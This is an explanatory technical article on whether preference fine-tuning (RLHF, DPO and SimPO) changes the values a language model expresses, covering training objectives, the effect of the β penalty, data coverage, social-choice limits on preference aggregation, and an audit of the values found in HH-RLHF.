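# What limits preference fine-tuning: the dataset or the learning algorithm

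## Preference fine-tuning and the two explanations for its limits

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less willing to help with harmful requests. They often describe the result as alignment with human values, but it is less clear how much this stage changes the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through training and found that preference fine-tuning on widely used datasets barely changed the positions the models expressed on contested topics such as abortion. There are two obvious explanations. The paired responses may differ too little in values for the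 model to learn much from them, or the training algorithms may keep the model too close to where it started.

### The training sequence

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text. The people who wrote that text often disagreed, and a pretrained model can continue a passage in the voice of any of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The later stages of training have to select the wanted behaviour from everything the pretrained model can do.

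Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next: the model is trained to imitate example responses, so that it habitually answers questions and follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the classic version of the sequence, which they used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then compared model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, without human labels, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.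 This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

DPO (direct preference optimization) and its variant SimPO (simple preference optimization) skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the preference pairs. "Preference fine-tuning" covers all of these methods. Newer pipelines often add another training stage afterward. For example, in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained an openly documented family of models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check answers to math and coding problems, and a language model grades open-ended chat.

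The responses in a pair can come from the model being trained (on-policy data) or from other models or earlier versions of it (off-policy data). PPO generates new responses during training, while DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe these pairs as samples from the SFT model, but note that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets.

### What a pair can differ in

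Take an invented prompt, "Should our town close its centre to cars?", and two invented pairs of responses.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pair differing in style | There are good reasons on both sides. A ban would mean cleaner air and safer streets, but it would make life harder for some shops and for people who cannot walk far. The town could try it at weekends first. | Depends. Better air, safer streets, but bad for some shops and people who can't walk far. Maybe try weekends first. |
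| Pair differing in values | Yes. Clean air and children's safety matter more than parking at the shop door, and the town should go ahead even if some drivers object. | No. People should be free to drive where they need to go, and the council has no business risking shopkeepers' livelihoods for quieter streets. |

Training on the first pair pushes a model towards fuller and more courteous sentences without changing its position on the ban, while training on the second pushes it towards one side. The algorithm receives both pairs in the same form, as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no reason given for the choice. If the chosen response in the second pair were also the longer one, it would be impossible to tell from that pair alone whether it was preferred for its length or for its point about clean air.

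### The objectives

The standard versions of all three methods rest on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

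Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (loser), and $r(x,y)$ the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, about 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The formula is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences can be circular and that different annotators want different things.

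RLHF with PPO then looks for the language model that does best on the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\theta$ is its adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ means average) that the reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, gives to responses that $\pi_\theta$ generates for prompts from the set $\mathcal{D}$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how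 far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more, and β (beta) sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing departures from the SFT model. First, a reward model is only accurate on responses similar to those it was trained on, so a model that moves too far from the SFT model can get high scores for bad text. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason concerns values, but the penalty also applies to departures from whatever values the SFT model expresses.

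In addition to this penalty, PPO clips each update so that the model cannot move far from its own previous version (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Clipping is easy to confuse with the penalty, but it limits the size of each step, while the penalty limits the model's distance from the starting point, however many steps it takes.

DPO starts from the same objective and rearranges it so that the reward model disappears. Each preference pair has the following loss, and training minimises its average over the dataset:

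$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each reward with a score $h(y)$. This score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model currently gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every score is zero and the formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss falls as the ratio for the chosen response rises relative to the ratio for the rejected one. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, as it does in PPO.

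Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept this shape but removed the reference model from the score altogether:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad h(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, so the score is an average per token and does not penalise a response merely for being long. The target margin γ (gamma) is how much higher the chosen response should score than the rejected one. β still appears, but here it only scales the scores and does not penalise departure from a reference model. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. To keep the model from forgetting what it knew, they rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models.

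### Who writes the responses and who judges them

Six datasets account for much of the research on this question.

- HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers choose between two responses, mostly from the company's own 52-billion-parameter models. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response; those trying to provoke harm picked the worse one, so the label has to be reversed for training.
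- UltraFeedback has responses from a pool of 17 models, four for each prompt. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 score them.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has responses from models of the Llama family. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, present its labels as human preferences; part of the data judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and part weighs them together.
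- HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has mostly model-written responses and ratings by paid human annotators.
- Community Alignment, from Meta, has model-written responses and choices by people in five countries.
- Dolci is the training data for Olmo 3. In many of its preference pairs Qwen3 32B, a fairly large open model, wrote the chosen response and its much smaller sibling Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. A GPT model judged a further portion.

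The phrase "human preferences" is used for all of this data, although much of it contains no human judgement of the responses. Bhatia and colleagues describe the preference data behind PPO, DPO and SimPO as human-annotated, but they train on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Nobody judges the individual responses in Dolci's Qwen pairs. Ettinger and colleagues assume that the answer from the larger model, which is about fifty times the size of the other, is better.

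Annotators and their instructions affect what a model can learn from preference pairs. Cui and colleagues write that preference data, at sufficient scale, reflect the intrinsic values of the annotators. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the annotator, so its data would reflect GPT-4's values, and only as far as the scoring rules allowed. Those rules cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not which side a response should take on an issue such as closing a town centre to cars. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues gave looser instructions, letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This leaves more room for personal values to influence the data and makes it harder to know which ones did.

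### Values, stances and gaps

Here, a value is a normative consideration that shapes a model's answer to a question that facts alone do not settle. Bhatia and colleagues contrast asking what the current immigration rate is, which has a factual answer, with asking whether to stop immigration, which calls for a judgement. Nobody can observe a value directly, so they use the stance of a response, meaning whether it supports, opposes or stays neutral on a topic. They sample several responses to each of many questions on a topic and average the probabilities of the three stances. A model that averages 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% oppose on immigration has, by this measure, a pro-immigration value.

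Other studies define "values" differently. Some have a model rank many values against each other, so that it might place honesty above kindness, or personal freedom above public health. Others measure safe refusal, meaning whether the model declines to help with a crime or to produce abuse. A finding on one measure is at best weak evidence about the others, because a model can learn to refuse to give instructions for a bank robbery without changing its stance on immigration, and two models can hold the same stance for different reasons. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

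Two further terms describe the data. The value gap of a pair is how far its chosen and rejected responses differ in the values they express, regardless of direction. The net value difference of a dataset is the average chosen-minus-rejected difference on one value, counted with its sign. If $s_v(y)$ is a score for how strongly response $y$ expresses value $v$, and the dataset has $N$ pairs, then

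$$\text{average gap}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_v(y_{w,i}) - s_v(y_{l,i})\big|, \qquad \text{net difference}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_v(y_{w,i}) - s_v(y_{l,i})\big)$$

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs like the second one in the table, and a response scores +1 for favouring the ban and −1 for opposing it. If annotators chose the pro-ban response 500 times and the anti-ban response 500 times, the average gap is 2, the largest possible, and the net difference is zero. If the split is 900 to 100 in favour of the pro-ban response, the average gap is still 2, but the net difference is 1.6.

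Bhatia and colleagues use "low value gap" to describe chosen and rejected responses with similar distributions of values. This usage does not distinguish between datasets where the responses within each pair express similar values and datasets where they differ strongly but the differences cancel out across pairs.

### Stating the explanations so that they can fail

Bhatia and colleagues put the central question plainly: does the lack of movement belong to the algorithms, or does it depend on the dataset?

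If the data are the limit, better pairs should change the model's values under any reasonable algorithm. The test is to replace ordinary pairs with pairs that have a large gap and a consistent direction, while keeping the starting model, the algorithm and its settings the same. An algorithm can fairly be called reasonable if, at the same settings, it visibly changes something else, such as the tone or length of responses. Without a criterion like this, a defender of the explanation could dismiss every algorithm that fails as unreasonable.

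Data can also fall short in several ways. The responses may be too alike, or their differences may cancel out across the dataset. The prompts may also seldom raise questions of values, which better labels would not fix. In the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct models, for example, about 40% of prompts concern mathematics, coding or science.

If the algorithm is the limit, a model's values should stay the same even when the pairs contrast strongly. The most obvious possible cause is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If that is the cause, lowering β in PPO or DPO, which weakens this penalty, should let the values change. SimPO has no such penalty, so if a model trained with SimPO on strongly contrasting pairs also kept its values, the penalty could not be the only cause.

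A third candidate is that pretraining and SFT have already fixed the model's values by the time preference fine-tuning begins. In the strong form of this explanation, no ordinary amount of later training would shift them. In a weaker form, later training could shift them but has so far not pushed the model to change. The strong form is hard to tell apart from the algorithmic explanation because the reference model is usually the SFT model, so in both cases the trained model resembles its starting point. Changing β could separate the two, since it should have a large effect if the penalty is responsible and a rather small one if the values are hard to shift. Starting from several SFT models with different stances would also help, by showing how much of each trained model's final stance was already present in its SFT model.

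The explanations can also both be true. Contrasting pairs might change values only when β is low, or only in a direction the SFT model already leans. Both the data and the algorithm would then be limits, and which one appeared to matter would depend on what an experiment held fixed. An experiment that varies only the pairs or only the algorithm cannot detect this interaction. Detecting it requires varying both together, preferably from more than one starting model.

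## Theory: what pairwise comparisons can teach and what each algorithm does with them

### What a pair can teach about a value

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up a few features, each multiplied by a weight. One feature might be how clearly the response is written, and another how strongly it favours closing the town centre to cars. Real reward models are neural networks and are much messier, but in this simple version we can work out exactly what a preference pair does to each weight. Write the reward as

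$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k$ is how strongly the response shows feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that feature. Let $\Delta f_k$ be the chosen response's amount of feature $k$ minus the rejected response's amount, and let $m = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta f_k$ be the margin between their rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Training moves the weight on a value $v$ in proportion to the negative gradient:

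$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_v} = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\Delta f_v$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice, and is the same for every feature. The factor $\Delta f_v$ is the difference in how strongly the two responses express the value. If both express it equally, $\Delta f_v$ is zero and the pair has no effect on that weight, however much the responses differ in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, gives the general rule that pairwise comparisons can identify only those directions in a reward model's parameters that change the differences between rewards.

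If all the weights start at zero, $1-\sigma(m)$ is one half for every pair, so the average push on a value at the start of training is half the dataset's net value difference. Here are three invented datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Net value difference | Average push per pair | Total push over one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 60,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Contrasting | 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1,600 |
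| Split | 60,000 | 0 (every pair differs by 0.8, but half the labels go each way) | 0 | 0 |

The totals assume that the weights stay close to zero during the pass. Faint's push per pair is 40 times smaller than Contrasting's, but it has 15 times as many pairs, so its total is more than a third as large. A small difference can therefore add up if it is consistent.

How far the weight grows depends on the individual differences behind the average. If every chosen response in Faint is ahead by exactly 0.02, the labels never contradict each other, and increasing the weight always lowers the loss. The net difference would also be 0.02 if the responses in each pair differed by 0.8 and annotators picked the one higher on the value 51.25% of the time. The weight would then settle at about 0.06, where the model's predictions match the 51.25%, and further passes over the data would not change it.

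An obvious difference in style can also use up most of the training signal before a faint difference in values has had much effect. If the chosen responses are written much more clearly than the rejected ones, the weight on clarity grows quickly, and the margin grows with it. At a margin of 3, the shared factor has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the updates to the weights on all other features are about a tenth of their original size.

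But a value can move even when no annotator cares about it. Suppose annotators judge only clarity, but the clearer responses happen to favour the car ban more often. Then $\Delta f_v$ is positive on average and the weight on the ban rises too, at least until there are enough pairs to separate the two features. A correlation inside the language model can have a similar effect. If the two responses in every pair take the same position on the ban but the chosen ones have a more measured tone, training pushes the model towards that tone. If the model mostly uses that tone when it is being neutral, it may then become more neutral about the ban.

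This is one reason why the argument is only a sketch for neural networks. Their features are not fixed in advance, and the same parameters affect many features at once. DPO's gradient does have the same general shape as the one above:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(h(y_w)-h(y_l))\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

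If two responses take the same stance, the parts of the two bracketed gradients that concern stance should mostly cancel, though they may not cancel completely. It's therefore reasonable to expect that training on pairs of responses with similar values will change the model's values little, but this isn't proven. It also matters how similar the responses within each pair are in real datasets, which audits have measured.

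### What the optimiser does with a reward

Now suppose the data do contain a usable signal and the reward favours one stance. How far should the model move? The RLHF objective has an exact answer. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and what remains is

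$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training doesn't affect $\log Z$, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, when the trained model equals $\pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model expresses a stance 5% of the time, and every response with that stance has the same reward advantage over every response without it. The initial odds of the stance are 1 to 19. With β = 1, an advantage of 1 multiplies these odds by $e$, about 2.7, which raises the stance's frequency to 12.5%. With β = 0.1, the same advantage multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

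| Reward advantage of the stance | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.999 |

The trained model depends only on the advantage divided by β, so weak data and a strong penalty can have the same effect. An advantage of 0.1 at β = 0.1 gives the same model as an advantage of 1 at β = 1. Someone who sees only the trained model can't tell whether the data or the penalty limited it. The top row is the exception, because when the reward is the same for every stance, no value of β changes the stance.

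The table also shows that a low β exaggerates whatever the labels favour. Under Bradley-Terry, an advantage of 1 means that people prefer one stance about 73% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of taking that stance by the odds that people prefer it, and at β = 0.1 by those odds raised to the tenth power. As β approaches zero, the model collapses onto the highest-scoring answer, which the penalty is meant to prevent, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that minority views disappear in the process.

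The outcome also depends on the reference model. A stance with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, a stance that appears in one in ten million of the reference model's responses would reach only about 0.2%. SFT can therefore limit what preference fine-tuning achieves even when the reward is right and the penalty is weak.

### Sampling and coverage

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best possible model, which a training run may not reach. PPO learns from responses the model generates, so it can directly reinforce a stance only after the model has expressed it. A 5% stance would appear about 1,500 times if each of the 31,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's PPO stage raised the issue once. The one-in-ten-million stance would almost certainly never appear, so PPO would not directly produce even the small increase that the formula allows. The stance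 could still become more likely indirectly, through parameters it shares with responses that do appear.

DPO doesn't have this problem if the dataset contains the rare stance, because it trains on whatever responses the pairs contain. But its loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may not appear in any pair.

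*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly DPO's loss responds to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is more sensitive to the less likely response, which tends to be the rejected one as training proceeds. The paper also simulated 100 possible responses arranged along a line. When the pairs came evenly from the whole line, DPO's largest updates could be far from both the responses the model produced and the responses people preferred. When the pairs came from the model's own distribution, DPO and a PPO-like update behaved similarly. This is useful support for on-policy data, but the paper assumes that updating one response has almost no effect on any other, which excludes the kind of spillover through which a value might spread from one topic to another.

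Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those a model might produce. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO and similar methods can be sure of reaching the best model only if the data cover the responses of every model that training might produce. For the same guarantee, reinforcement learning that generates its own responses needs data that cover only the best model's responses. This advantage for PPO is limited where values are concerned, because its reward model learns from the same kind of pairs. If none of them contrast two stances on immigration, the scores it gives to newly generated responses on immigration are guesses.

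### When PPO and DPO share an optimum

DPO's derivation rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to write any reward as β times the log-ratio of some model to the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels within a pair. Fitting these log-ratios to the pairs is then the same as fitting a reward model and finding its $\pi^*$. For the two procedures to end at the same model, they must use the same pairs, reference model and β. The pairs must also connect all the responses that the reference model can produce, the reward model and the language model must be flexible enough to represent the solution, and both training runs must reach their optimum.

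The two procedures are equivalent even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, though both then reach the same wrong answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) confirms that, in its setting, the equivalence also holds when people have different preferences.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, claim to have proved that DPO's target is not $\pi^*$, contrary to the original account. It's hard to see how this could be true if all the conditions above hold, so the claim presumably depends on relaxing one of them. In practice at least one always fails, because no dataset covers every response a language model can write.

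β also works differently in PPO and DPO. PPO applies its penalty throughout training. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the constraint holds only at the optimum and doesn't limit the steps toward it. Most preference pairs have a single label, which looks like a unanimous preference. The reward gap that best fits a unanimous preference is infinite, so whatever β is, DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. With a larger β, a smaller change in probability produces the same fall in the loss, so the model moves away from its starting point more slowly. Stopping training also keeps a DPO model near its starting point, and an experiment that varies only β will miss this effect. SimPO has no reference model, so it doesn't share DPO's optimum, and any closeness to the SFT model comes from where training starts and how long it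 lasts.

### When people disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a single reward to learn. Real datasets pool the choices of many people, and some of the problems this causes remain however many pairs are collected. Most of the results below concern whether a model moves in the right direction, rather than whether it moves at all. They still matter for value alignment, because a model that moves far towards the wrong target is no better than one that doesn't move.

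Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the annotator. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. The reason is fairly simple. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the loss is at its minimum when, for every response $a$,

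$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a\succ b)$$

The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users find this information a small nuisance, worth −1 each, and the other 20% gain 50 each. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The reward model therefore scores leaving it out higher by log 4, about 1.4. If the reference model mentions the grant in half of its answers, the optimal model at β = 0.1 mentions it in about one answer in a million. Lowering β would move the model further from what is best on average.

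Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that if hidden context acts as the same kind of random noise on every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. In general, though, they prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover that ranking from binary comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. That limit comes from the data format. The Borda result is about the aggregation rule, which is how the loss combines conflicting labels. *Differential Voting* (2026) supports this reading by constructing losses that correspond to other classical voting rules. Neither problem comes from PPO or DPO as optimisers.

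It is less clear how much the Borda result applies to real datasets. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates it under the same conditions of infinite comparisons and a fully flexible reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a contrasting result. When each comparison has a single evaluator, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and picks a response that beats all others head to head, if there is one, which the Borda count can fail to do. Most public datasets have few labels per pair, so they don't match the Borda theorem's assumptions very well.

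There is some evidence that hidden context matters in practice. A reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF gets no information about which choices were about helpfulness and which about harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness choices for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. They did not test language models trained with these reward models.

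Disagreement can also make the signal disappear, as in the Split dataset. An even split might mean that two camps hold strong and opposite views, or that nobody cares and the form required an answer. In either case, a reward model gives both stances the same score, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm the 50–50 split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity and what binary labels can reveal about lasting differences between people when a forced choice may be hiding ties.

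### How much average utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues put a number on the cost. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

$$p(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ (kappa) is how reliably people choose the response they like more. The paper writes β for it, but it has nothing to do with the penalty for leaving the reference model. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

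$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the floor is about 2.34. In other words, there are populations for which any method gets less than half of the achievable utility, even with infinitely many users.

The proof describes a small minority who love one particular response and a majority who mildly prefer all the others. The two groups are balanced so that every response beats every other exactly half of the time. The labels are then as random as coin flips, so no algorithm can use them to find the response that is worth much more on average. As with the Split dataset, the labels provide no signal for changing the model, although here a change would help. The data format causes this problem, because a single anonymous choice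 reveals too little about how much the chooser cares.

RLHF and DPO can do worse than this floor. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, their worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, which is about twice the floor. With a limit on the distance from the reference model, it can grow exponentially. In the example that shows this, most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never writes. Those comparisons distort the ranking of the responses it does write, and the limit on distance stops the trained model from switching to the popular response, so it ends up with one that only a tiny minority wants. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other model within the same distance would beat on average, achieves the floor in every case. So the excess distortion comes from the aggregation rule,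 and off-policy comparisons and the limit on distance make it worse. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference model.

These are worst cases for a single prompt and are a poor guide to the typical loss. A follow-up from October 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth), suggests that knowing something about the user helps. It lets a model respond differently to users from different groups, which may overlap, and its algorithm meets the same bound for every group at once. The bound cannot be improved if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, but distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, when nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, where preferences are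 simpler than on a topic like abortion, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with this algorithm, against 1.28 with Nash learning.

### When people agree but the labels give only an order

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, rule out disagreement by assuming unlimited, perfect labels collected during training. They treat a pretrained model as a set of abilities, and post-training as learning which ability to use for which prompt. The model can't tell every prompt apart, so it has to make one choice for many prompts. Under these assumptions, for any pretrained model and any algorithm that uses only preferences, there is some goal for which the best achievable result beats the algorithm's result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of abilities.

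An invented example shows why. A model can't distinguish three users who ask about a medicine, so it must give all of them either a brief answer or a cautious one. For two of them the brief answer is slightly better, worth 0.6 against 0.5. For the third it is dangerous, worth 0 against 0.9. The brief answer wins two of the three comparisons, but the cautious one is worth more in total, 1.9 against 1.2. The labels are correct and nobody disagrees, but the labels record only which answer is better, not by how much. Zhao and colleagues therefore blame the use of such ordinal data, rather than the optimiser or any conflict between annotators.

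*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no algorithm using only ordinal feedback can always select the most preferred model. It also tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the model got steadily worse on some of them. DPO was making trade-offs between prompts, and the labels contained no information about which trade-offs people would accept.

The main objection is that noisy choices carry information about preference strength. If people choose by the standard Bradley-Terry formula, a response chosen 88% of the time is preferred more strongly than one chosen 73% of the time, and enough repeated comparisons reveal the utilities. Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone can rely on it, because the exact form of the noise is hard to verify and the impossibility result holds again under a different version of the formula. *ResponseRank*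 (2025) argues that reward models pick up preference strength implicitly, since RLHF would otherwise work much worse than it does. It also notes that many datasets have only one label per comparison, and a single label can't show whether people would choose that response 73% or 88% of the time. The reward model has to infer that from similar pairs.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is less convincing than the theorem. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning questions, and it usually preferred the direct answer to one that included backtracking and self-checking. Training on these preferences may well discourage a useful habit. But the same model would probably have given the direct answer a higher numerical score too, so the result reflects Gemini's preference for direct answers at least as much as the ordinal format.

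In theory, their proposed remedy needs only a small number of cardinal judgements, which record how good a response is or how much better it is than another, to keep the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of abilities. Some datasets already contain such judgements, such as the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, but converting these into chosen and rejected pairs for DPO discards the size of the difference. Keeping it would still not help with contested values, which those scores don't cover.

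## Audits: which values appear in preference datasets and how far paired responses differ

A pair whose two responses express a value equally has no direct effect on a reward model's weight for that value. Audits of preference datasets by several research groups help show how common such pairs are. "The values in a dataset" can mean several things, because each step in making a preference dataset raises a separate question about values. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps: someone writes a prompt, usually a model writes the candidate responses, and usually a person labels one of them as better.

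- How many prompts call for a value judgement at all?
- How far do the two responses differ in the values they express?
- Which side do the labels favour?

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. A dataset full of questions about abortion has many value-laden prompts, but a model would learn little about abortion from it if every response summarised both sides with equal care. A large value gap between paired responses doesn't settle the third question either, since the labels may be evenly split.

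### What the texts are about

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) first built a list of values suited to AI data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value", narrowed 2,361 results to 120 articles, and grouped the main value in each article into seven categories. Five researchers then sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into these categories, one per text. To check consistency, all five had first labelled the same 200 texts independently, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

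| Category | Share of texts | What the user wanted in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | To find somewhere to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | To know which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | To rob a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | To make society less beneficial to women |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | To feel more comfortable around people |
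| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | To lose ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | To buy a slave |

About two thirds of the texts fall into the two categories about information. The categories don't separate facts from values, so the other third is not the share of pairs that concern values. The question about losing weight counts as well-being, although most of a good answer would be factual, and a request for information can still call for a judgement.

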